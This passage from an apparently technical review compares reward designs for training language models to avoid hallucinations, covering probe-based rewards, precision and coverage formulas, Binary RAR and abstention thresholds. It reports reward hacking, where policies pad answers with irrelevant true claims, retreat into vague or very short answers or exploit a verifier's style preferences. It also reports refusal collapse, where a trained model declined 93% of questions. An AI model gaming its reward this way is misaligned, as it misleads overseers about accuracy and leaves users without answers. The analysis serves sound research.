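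The last 13 points include errors that the reader still sees, followed by a correction or retraction. Of the errors the probes caught, the policy fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. In about 3% of answers, a bad intervention disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail, later wrote that it was not familiar with any such case, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

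Training also made the model less likely to maintain true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original model maintained 29% to 44% of them, depending on the run, while the trained policy changed or withdrew nearly all of them. The probes wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. The reward rules give credit only for corrections and retractions, and the two scoring probes had been trained only on claims that Gemini had labeled unsupported.

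### High validation scores and missed errors

In validation, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94, where random guessing would score 0.5. In use, with corrections inserted, the system caught only 56% of errors, although 85% of the claims it flagged were wrong.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks claims, regardless of threshold, while recall measures the share of errors that score above one fixed threshold. The inputs differ too, because Gemini marked the claim boundaries in validation, while in use the probe depends on the localisation probe, which may mark the wrong text or miss a claim.

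Changes to the policy explain little of the shortfall, since the system caught 62% of errors in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's answers when nothing was inserted. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also flag more true claims, which the trained policy would then withdraw. A builder therefore has to choose the threshold using the complete system, with claim boundaries from the localisation probe.

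The scoring probes seem to use information that the model's own ratings miss. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim. Choosing the best response by probe score resolved about 34% of the errors, compared with 22% when using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations, because the probes were trained on several hundred thousand graded examples and Gemma rated the responses without such training. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before.

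### The cost estimate leaves out the labels

Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes. The Gemini figure is the search fee alone:

32,768 responses × 300 steps × $35 / 1,000 = $344,064

The probe figure of $3,818 covers 12.43 hours on 128 H200 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Both calculations are correct, and their ratio is about 90, but the probe figure excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. The paper gives enough detail to estimate the search fees for those labels at the same $35 rate.

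| Labelling work | Search requests | Search fees |
|---|---|---|
| Five million claims, checked twice in batches of ten | 995,000 | $34,800 |
| Graded corrections and retractions | 659,000 | $23,100 |
| Total | 1,654,000 | $57,900 |

This estimate leaves out the price of Gemini's tokens, as does the $344,064 figure. With the labels included, the probe method costs about $61,700 for the first run, and the saving falls from 90-fold to 5.6-fold. Each further run with the same probes adds about $3,800, so the saving over ten runs of this size would be about 36-fold.

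The probes' cost advantage also depends on comparing them with an expensive search service. Serper charges $0.75 per 1,000 searches, so one search for each of the 9.8 million responses would cost about $7,400. A verifier to read the results would add to that cost, but the probes' advantage would still be much smaller than it is over Gemini.

### Confident errors

The main objection to all these methods is that they can reward a false claim if the model is confident in it. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, and 60 of the false ones look just like true claims in the model's confidence or activations. Training that removes the other 240 lowers the error rate from 30% to 60 / 760, or 7.9%. The remaining false claims score as highly as true ones, so the reward does not discourage them and may even encourage more of them.

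Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the starting model's knowledge as a guide could reinforce its mistakes. They argue that their truthfulness model should correct some of them because it learned from claims checked against Wikipedia. Prasad and colleagues likewise trained their probes on search results instead of the model's own judgments. FactTune-MC has no such protection, since its score uses no external labels.

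External labels reduce the problem, but they can't add information that a probe's inputs lack. If Gemma learned a false birthplace from many web pages, its activations for that birthplace may resemble its activations for a true one. A probe can still learn from labels that some kinds of claim, such as detailed citations, are often wrong. That would be useful, but it wouldn't let the probe detect whether a particular citation exists.

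KLCF's 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model was right 83.5% of the time, with an F1 of 0.842, on a balanced set of 3,000 supported and refuted claims. If supported claims are the positive class, these figures imply that it accepts about 88% of supported claims and 21% of refuted ones, which gives a rough indication of how many confident errors remain. Without extra training, the same model already reached 81% accuracy when given a few examples.

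The model's accuracy on invented details is less certain. The training data excluded claims with too little evidence, which made up about 17% of the total, while refuted claims made up only 4%. Because sources rarely contradict invented details, the model had little chance to learn from them.

Every error the probes miss is also absent from training, because the policy never has to respond to it. Prasad and colleagues do not report how many of those errors the model was confident about. One way to find out would be to ask the model each question many times and measure how well the probes detect the wrong answers it repeats consistently. A cascade that starts with a probe, like those described earlier, would usually miss the errors that the probe misses.

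### Learning to satisfy the probe

A policy might also learn to write text that makes the probe score a bad correction highly. Prasad and colleagues try to prevent this by running the probe on the frozen copy of Gemma, so the policy can change the activations that the probe reads only through the text it writes. The legibility and substantiveness checks block some crude tricks. A KL penalty also discourages drift, but only loosely, because the current policy replaces the reference model every 192 steps.

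As evidence that this worked, Prasad and colleagues report that Gemini, which the policy did not train against directly, also judged the corrections to be better. Without selection among candidates, the share of caught errors that the policy fixed rose from 4% to 17% over 360 steps. When the probes selected among candidates, about 55% of caught errors were fixed, whether the probes read the frozen copy's activations or the trained policy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but they accept that further training could change this.

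Gemini is only a partly independent judge because it also labeled the probes' training data, using the same prompts and tools. If it tends to accept plausible but wrong corrections, the probes may have learned to accept them too, and the evaluation would count them as successes. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand but report no error rate for Gemini's labels. They also tested only one model and one training length, so it is unclear how well the safeguard would work with a larger policy or a much longer run. The same uncertainty applies to using the probes as monitors after training.

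KLCF shows why a rising score needs an outside check. Its average truth score rose from about 0.85 to 0.95 during training, while external precision ended at 70% on LongFact and 55% on LongWiki. The figures should not be expected to match exactly, because the training and test prompts differed and claims without evidence count as failures in the external measures. But a developer who looked only at the reward would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

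The builder can afford to check the probes periodically against a verifier that reads evidence. Scoring 200 fresh rollouts costs about $28, at the 14 cents per response calculated earlier for searches and the verifier's GPUs. If the probe scores keep rising while the verifier's scores stall or fall, the builder can stop the run and retrain the probes on the policy's recent answers.

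## Turning verdicts into a reward for long answers

The optimiser needs a single number for each answer, whether the verdicts come from a search-based verifier or a probe. The formula that combines perhaps 25 verdicts into that number determines which answers training makes more common. A poor formula lets a policy raise its score by writing very little, adding true but irrelevant statements, or replacing details with generalities.

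### Why precision alone fails

Precision is S / T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Deleting a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. A policy that keeps deleting the claims least likely to be supported ends up with the one-sentence answer described earlier, which scores 100%.

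A policy can also raise its precision by keeping its doubtful claims and adding safe ones. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 60%. If it adds 20 supported claims about a neighbouring subject, its precision rises to 32 out of 40, or 80%, but it still contains the same eight unsupported claims. The immigration-law facts in the answer about Leon Wildes were filler of this kind.

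Vagueness is harder to spot. Chen and colleagues compare two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Before training, the model invented a founder and an annual number of emergency visits, and it listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. After training, it left these out and added the hospital's street address, but it also wrote that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties", which is true of nearly every large hospital. A claim-by-claim checker gives this statement as much credit as the address.

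### A reward with three terms

For an answer in the required format, Chen and colleagues' reward is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + S) + μ · R

R is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims and penalises very short answers. One true claim scores 1/2, while ten true claims score 10/11, or about 0.91. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this term favours more claims at the same precision even when λ is zero. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value if the claim's chance of being supported is above the current value, S / (T + 1), and safe filler nearly always meets that condition.

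Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less to the reward. The first ten add 2.4λ, while going from 30 to 40 adds only 0.28λ.

The judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also writes the reference answer. Its prompt tells it to ignore length and not to check facts, since the other reward terms cover accuracy. If all four rollouts for a question beat the reference answer, R adds the same amount to each and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average. R therefore mainly guards against answers worse than the starting model's.

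### What each term did in training

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five settings of λ and μ. The table gives averages over their six sets of test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
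| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward used only the precision term, the answers did not get shorter. They contained more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the new facts were less relevant.

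Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but irrelevant. A builder who tracked only those two measures would have chosen this version, even though it had the lowest win rate with GPT-4o as judge. The size of the change is puzzling because, at λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The paper reports no repeated runs, so part of the difference between these two rows may be chance.

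Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with training on precision alone, it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer.

The last two rows include all three terms. With λ at 0.01, the answers contain more facts than with precision and relevance alone, and the win rate stays just above 50%. With λ at 0.1, the win rate falls below 50% again. Precision is almost the same in both rows, but the answers contain about a third more unsupported claims when λ is 0.1 (17.0 instead of 12.8).

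Chen and colleagues chose as their main model the one trained on precision plus relevance, without the detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points above the starting model's, and its answers contain 23% more supported claims. Supervised training before the online stage accounts for 10.9 of the 23.1 points. The model's win rate is 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four sets of prompts, so the average depends heavily on those two. Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains, although they ran only a tenth of the training (discussed in a later section). They also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of their model's biographies. The reward barely rose during that run, so training may not have caused them.

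### Four answers under two rewards

Scoring a few invented answers by hand before training shows which answers a formula rewards most. The table uses λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1. Its last column shows an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if an answer has no false claims and 0 otherwise. The values in that column hold if the unsupported claims are false and the verifier detects them.

| Answer | Supported claims | Judge prefers it | Three-term reward | All-or-nothing reward |
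|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1 of 1 | No | 0.507 | 1 |
| On topic | 20 of 25 | Yes | 0.900 | 0 |
| Mostly filler | 24 of 25 | No | 0.955 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 of 0 | No | 0 | 1 |

The on-topic answer gets 20/26 + 0.01 · ln 21 + 0.1 = 0.769 + 0.030 + 0.100 ≈ 0.90. The filler answer gets 24/26 + 0.01 · ln 25 = 0.923 + 0.032 ≈ 0.96. The filler answer scores higher because its lead in precision, 0.154, exceeds the 0.1 that the on-topic answer gains from the judge's preference. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, training would make both long answers more likely, with a slightly larger push for the filler answer.

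A relevance weight of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten points of precision, and a policy can offset it by padding. Adding 18 true statements to the on-topic answer raises the reward by more than 0.1, so padding increases the total reward even if the judge no longer prefers the answer.

In this example, the on-topic answer wins only if μ is above 0.156. But a larger μ gives more influence to a judge that is instructed not to check facts. At μ = 0.2, an answer with 15 of 25 claims supported scores 0.805 if the judge prefers it, and one with 20 of 25 supported scores 0.800 if the judge doesn't, so the preferred answer wins despite having five more errors.

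The builder could instead multiply precision by R, so that accuracy can't compensate for irrelevance. But the judge's mistakes then become very harmful, because an accurate answer that narrowly loses the comparison gets no reward.

The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite problem. It favours the refusal and the single-claim answer, and it gives the on-topic answer zero credit, the same as the filler answer.

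### Binary RAR

Binary RAR, from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier checks the whole response against passages from saved web pages, and the reward is 1 only if it finds no contradiction. The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to pass statements that the passages don't mention.

The paper compares Binary RAR with two other rewards: an LLM judge's rating of overall quality and a VeriScore reward based on claim-by-claim verdicts. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rates cover biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to general instructions with a reference model's, and corrects for answer length.

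| Reward | Hallucination rate, average | Biographies | WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

Both factuality rewards removed many errors, and they did equally well on WildHallucinations. They differed greatly on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost less than one. According to the paper, the VeriScore model had learned to write irrelevant facts and trivially true generalities. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR led more clearly in accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 37.7% compared with 46.9% for VeriScore, but its lead on AlpacaEval was narrower, at 43.0 compared with 38.4.

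In the biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This is much better than the rule guarantees, since a one-sentence biography would also have scored 1.

The comparison with VeriScore is less even than it looks in the table. The paper describes its VeriScore reward without a relevance term, which makes it closer to Chen and colleagues' precision-only version, which also lost comparisons, than to their main one. The VeriScore run also stopped after 1,000 steps, instead of the usual 2,000, to limit damage to other abilities.

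In an independent comparison, *Only Say What You Know* reran both rewards on four models and found almost no difference between them in F1@K, the combination of precision and recall described earlier.

| Model | Starting model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

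Llama improved by about 6.5 points under either reward, and the two smaller Qwen models hardly changed. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 39.9 to 40.1 with Binary RAR. Assuming K is 26, that score should have risen by roughly 12 points if the rerun had cut wrong claims as sharply as the original paper reports, so the rerun did not reproduce the effect on this model. The rerun comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, so the baselines may have had less tuning. F1@K also ignores relevance, so these scores don't show whether Binary RAR protects the quality of answers better than VeriScore does.

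### Which parts of the rule matter

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also tested three variants that each change part of Binary RAR, and rejected all of them.

| Variant | Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | 1 if the VeriScore is above a threshold of 0.5, otherwise 0 | Still sensitive to writing style, and general quality fell |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Share of claims that the evidence does not contradict | The policy wrote correct but less relevant statements |
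| Rating-based RAR | The same verifier's rating of factual accuracy from 0 to 10 | The policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles |

A yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself. Binary VeriScore sets its threshold at half the claims, so a policy can still get a bad answer past it by adding safe claims. Conflict-only VeriScore counts only contradictions, but it also scores a share of claims, so adding safe claims can always improve the score. Binary RAR prevents this because no amount of filler cancels out an error that the verifier has found. The rating-based variant also reads the whole response, but its scale from 0 to 10 lets the policy raise its reward through small changes in style that have nothing to do with accuracy.

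### One wrong verdict can fail a true answer

An all-or-nothing reward is very sensitive to a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier checks claims one at a time and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, independently of each other. An answer with one true claim passes 95% of the time, but an answer with 20 passes only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and an answer with 50 only 8%. Even a policy that never made a mistake would therefore learn to write less. A graded reward is far less sensitive, because one wrong rejection lowers S / (T + 1) for the 20-claim answer only from 20/21 to 19/21, about five percentage points.

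Binary RAR avoids most of this because its verifier gives one verdict on the whole response. If the verifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of fully true answers, the other 95% pass. The error rate may be higher for longer answers, since they contain more sentences to misread.

Searching for contradictions instead of support also helps. If the evidence doesn't address a tenth of true claims, a rule that requires support for every claim passes only 0.9^20, or 12%, of answers with 20 true claims. Binary RAR doesn't penalize claims that the evidence doesn't address, but this means invented details can pass too. A single call on a long answer may also miss a wrong date that a separate check of that claim would have caught.

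A binary reward also gives the optimiser little signal when few answers pass. The paper sampled eight rollouts per prompt. If each has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail 66% of the time, and GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. A graded reward would still score an answer with two errors above one with ten.

### Brevity and the KL penalty

In the exact solution from the first section, the reward enters only through the factor e^(r/β). All passing answers have the same r, so the reward does not change their probabilities relative to each other, and it does not favor a passing answer full of filler over one that is on topic.

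With a graded reward, even a small difference in score affects training. In the four-answer example, the filler answer leads the on-topic answer by 0.055. At β = 0.001, the value the paper used for Qwen3-8B, that lead would multiply the filler answer's odds against the on-topic answer by e^55. Real training stops long before that point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

A binary reward still favours short answers, because they pass more often. Suppose the starting model writes long answers 90% of the time, and 5% of its long answers and 60% of its short answers pass. If training removed every failing answer and changed nothing else, the ratio of long to short answers would be 0.9 × 0.05 to 0.1 × 0.6, and the share of short answers would rise from 10% to 57%. A binary reward also favours vague answers, because general statements rarely contradict anything.

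Every answer that passes gets the same reward, so only the KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model's usual length and detail. In one test with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers that scored well, and AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The test was presumably on Qwen3-4B, since the paper used 0.003 for that model's main run and trained Qwen3-8B at 0.001 without the same collapse. A value that is safe for one model may therefore fail on another, so a builder should try several while tracking answer length and a measure of quality separate from the reward.

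Binary RAR also gives a reward of 1 to a refusal. The next section covers how much credit an "I don't know" should get compared with a correct answer.

### Rewarding the facts an answer should contain

Unlike the rewards above, a rubric specifies which facts a good answer to a particular question should include, in the form of a checklist like KLCF's. For a question about Marie Curie, the rubric might list her discoveries, her two Nobel Prizes and the university where she taught. The coverage reward is then the share of these points that the answer addresses, weighted by importance.

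A reward for coverage alone is as easy to exploit as a reward for precision alone. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with coverage as the only reward. The answers became more complete, but also longer, less accurate and full of unnecessary material. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 10.6% of the time.

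Their own reward, FORK, combines coverage with a stricter form of precision. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a unit counts toward precision only if it is both correct and necessary. Each rubric point is worth one credit, split equally among the units that address it. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that an LLM grader sets for that answer. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

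Suppose an answer about Curie has four correct sentences. One covers her discoveries, two repeat the same facts about her prizes, and one says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Their credits are 1, ½, ½ and 0. With a threshold of ½, three of the four count, so precision is 0.75. The answer doesn't mention the university, so coverage is 2/3 if the three points have equal weight. With equal weight on precision and coverage, the reward is 0.71. Ten more true sentences about Poland would leave coverage unchanged but lower precision to 3/14 and the reward to 0.32. Under S / (T + 1), the same ten sentences would raise the score.

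FORK raised the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions. Coverage stayed about the same, and answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. One weakness of FORK as a factuality reward is that, as Ryu and colleagues describe it, an LLM grader judges whether each sentence is correct without searching for evidence, so it can make the same factual errors as the policy. The graders they considered were also less reliable at judging necessity than correctness.

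Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, combine rubrics with a check for support. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every question, and a third model merges the two into a list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. The score for coverage, C, is

C = 0.8 × (share of required points covered), until the answer covers them all

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (share of optional points covered), once it does

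An answer that covers seven of ten required points gets 0.56, however many optional points it adds. One that covers all ten and two of five optional points gets 0.88. The full reward is

reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · R

G is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. R is again a judge's preference for the answer over the starting model's answer.

The training set had 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. Writing and merging the rubrics takes three calls per prompt, or 12,000 in all. During training, one call per rollout judges both support and coverage, and a second gives R, neither of which needs a search. For prompts without a document, the judge relies on its internal knowledge, so confident errors are a risk here too.

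Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The first four columns of numbers in the table are averages over three of their four factual test sets, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The creative writing columns give the share of comparisons won against a fixed reference model. The training did not target creative writing.

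| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage | Qwen: creative writing | Llama: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 48% | 27% | 47% | 20.8% | 4.6% |
| G only | 55% | 43% | 64% | 29% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| G, number of supported sentences, R | 41% | 55% | 59% | 21% | 20.6% | 2.4% |
| G and C, equal weights | 34% | 63% | 63% | 60% | 18.0% | 2.8% |
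| G, C and R | 36% | 65% | 57% | 56% | 29.2% | 5.8% |
| C only | 13% | 71% | 20% | 69% | 37.6% | 5.6% |

In the fourth test set, models write biographies from memory. The starting Qwen model appears to cover 34% to 44% of the rubric, depending on the judge, while every trained version of Qwen and every version of Llama, including the untrained one, covers 11% or less. This gap looks like an error or a difference in set-up, and it exaggerates how much coverage Qwen lost in training. In the paper's averages, Qwen's coverage falls from 46% to 33% with G alone. Without the fourth test set, it falls from 48% to 43%, and there is a drop in only one of the two judges' scores.

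The Llama results are clearer. Rewarding G alone more than doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage from 47% to 29%. In early runs the answers shrank within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short ones. Counting supported sentences, as Chen and colleagues' detail term does, did not restore the missing content, but rewarding rubric coverage did. With equal weights on G and C, answers covered twice as much of the rubric as with G alone, and nearly as many were fully supported.

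Rewarding coverage alone made unsupported sentences more common in both models. The rubrics come from stronger models and may list facts that the policy has never learned and can cover only by guessing. KLCF's checklists avoid this by including only facts that the starting model produced at least once.

Wang and colleagues recommend the version with all three terms because only that version beat the starting model on both factual support and the other tasks, for both models. For a builder who cares only about factual answers, the Llama results support equal weights on G and C. One of the other tasks also uses checklists to score answers, which gives any rubric-trained model an advantage.

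Half of the reward still depends on G, which is all-or-nothing. Suppose that, in the earlier four-answer example, the on-topic answer covers eight of ten required points, the filler answer two and the single claim one. The on-topic answer correctly scores above the filler answer, with 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.36 against 0.06. But the single claim gets 0.53 and the refusal 0.50, so both beat the on-topic answer unless the length penalty lowers their scores. Replacing G with Chen and colleagues' S / (T + 1) gives 0.74 for the on-topic answer, 0.53 for the filler answer, 0.28 for the single claim and 0 for the refusal. KLCF, which adds a graded truth score to its checklist, is the closest design to this that researchers have tested.

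## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, while a grader that counts only correct answers gives it the same reward as a wrong one. The reward for abstaining determines how confident the policy must be before answering is worthwhile. Simple algebra gives the exact confidence threshold for short questions, where a grader can sort each reply into correct, wrong or abstaining.

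### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and an abstention a. If the policy's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p · c + (1 − p) · w on average. That is more than a when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

This threshold depends only on the relative position of a between w and c, so adding the same number to all three rewards, or doubling them all, does not change it.

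The table applies the rule to four rewards, including one from *TruthRL* by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) and one from *KnowRL* (2025). Both papers use GRPO to train models on short questions.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

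GRPO applies the same threshold within each group of rollouts. An abstention gets a positive advantage when its reward is above the group average, which happens exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the threshold. Under TruthRL's reward, a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions averages 0.25, so the abstentions get an advantage of −0.30. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5 and the abstentions get +0.71. Wei and colleagues' formula discourages abstaining only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although they say that one correct answer in the group is enough.

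Grading errors change how confident a model must be before answering earns more expected reward than abstaining. If a reward is designed to set this threshold at t, but the grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the threshold becomes (t − g) / (1 − f − g). A grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones raises a 50% threshold to 56%. It raises a 90% threshold to 100%, so a policy that maximised that reward would never answer.

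### Graders that give no credit for abstaining

When only correct answers earn points, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this keeps models guessing. In their account, learning to predict text already produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests penalise abstaining.

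"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that when answers score either 1 or 0, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Whatever the model believes about the right answer, some answer has a positive chance of scoring 1, while an abstention always scores 0. The paper also examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outranks an otherwise identical model that abstains. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that might still score an abstention below a fairly good answer containing errors.

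Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With these rewards, the rule above gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50% and 9 points when t is 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold. The proposal is for tests, but a builder could do the same in training by drawing a different threshold for each prompt and setting the reward to match.

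*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models trained on human preferences. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the reward model can score a plausible but made-up answer above "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues support this part of the explanation with a proof and a survey, not a training experiment, so they don't show how much of the guessing comes from graders. Developers also don't have to train with the score that benchmarks use. After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B abstained on many questions, but when the prompt required a best guess it did as well as before, scoring 20.6% on PopQA (20.2% before training) and 48.8% on GPQA (48.2% before). A model can therefore learn to abstain without losing its place on a leaderboard if the test explicitly asks for guesses.

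Better grading also can't give a model an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The rule assumes that the policy can estimate p, and a policy that can't will abstain on the wrong questions at any threshold. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into correct, wrong and "I don't know" incomplete, because it doesn't account for the seriousness of errors, hedging, omitted details or clarifying questions.

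### TruthRL: a threshold of one half

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also trained with a two-valued reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which has a threshold of zero. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong answers.

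| Setting and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% |
| From memory, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| From memory, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41.1% |
| With retrieved documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52.3% |
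| With retrieved documents, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70.3% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the rule. It also produced the most correct answers, but without documents it produced more wrong ones than the untrained model. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. It also lowered the share of correct answers from memory by about one point for Llama and about four for Qwen.

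The paper's main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, is also the average reward that TruthRL maximises, so a high score is partly to be expected. The separate shares of correct and wrong answers are more informative. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL's share of correct answers is 3.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward, and its share of wrong answers is 20.1 points lower. The two-valued reward would be better only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

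Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which tests the rule fairly directly. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstains more as the threshold rises, as it should. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, the abstention rate increases by 9.7 percentage points and the share of questions answered correctly falls by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers the model gave up were therefore correct, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. When the threshold rises from 25% to 50%, the figure is 13%, lower than predicted. These are net changes between separate training runs, so they can only roughly match the predictions.

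The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but its measure also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher than the version trained with 0, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on what an abstention is worth in the application.

A more elaborate version did worse. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. On those questions, they then rewarded abstaining with +1 and penalised every other reply. The main score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to labels that, as training went on, no longer matched which questions the model could answer.

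### KnowRL and refusal collapse

KnowRL has a higher threshold of two thirds. It begins with supervised training on examples of the desired behaviour (a "cold start") and then uses GRPO. Its reward also includes terms for correct formatting and for the factual accuracy of the reasoning.

The published result for KnowRL is a rise in accuracy from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models of this size. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this measure counts only the questions a model attempts. The starting model attempted 449 and got nine right. The KnowRL model refused 93% of the questions and got two of the remaining 35 right. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 1% to 19%, so the result is no evidence that the model gained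 factual knowledge.

The model did what its reward encouraged, and its average reward on those 500 questions, counting only the correctness term, rose from −0.74 to +0.87. With a threshold of two thirds, a model that can answer only 2% of the questions should refuse nearly all of them.

Amatya and colleagues also retrained KnowRL under several settings. The released code uses ten times the learning rate given in the paper and trains fewer added weights. The table shows the refusal rate during training.

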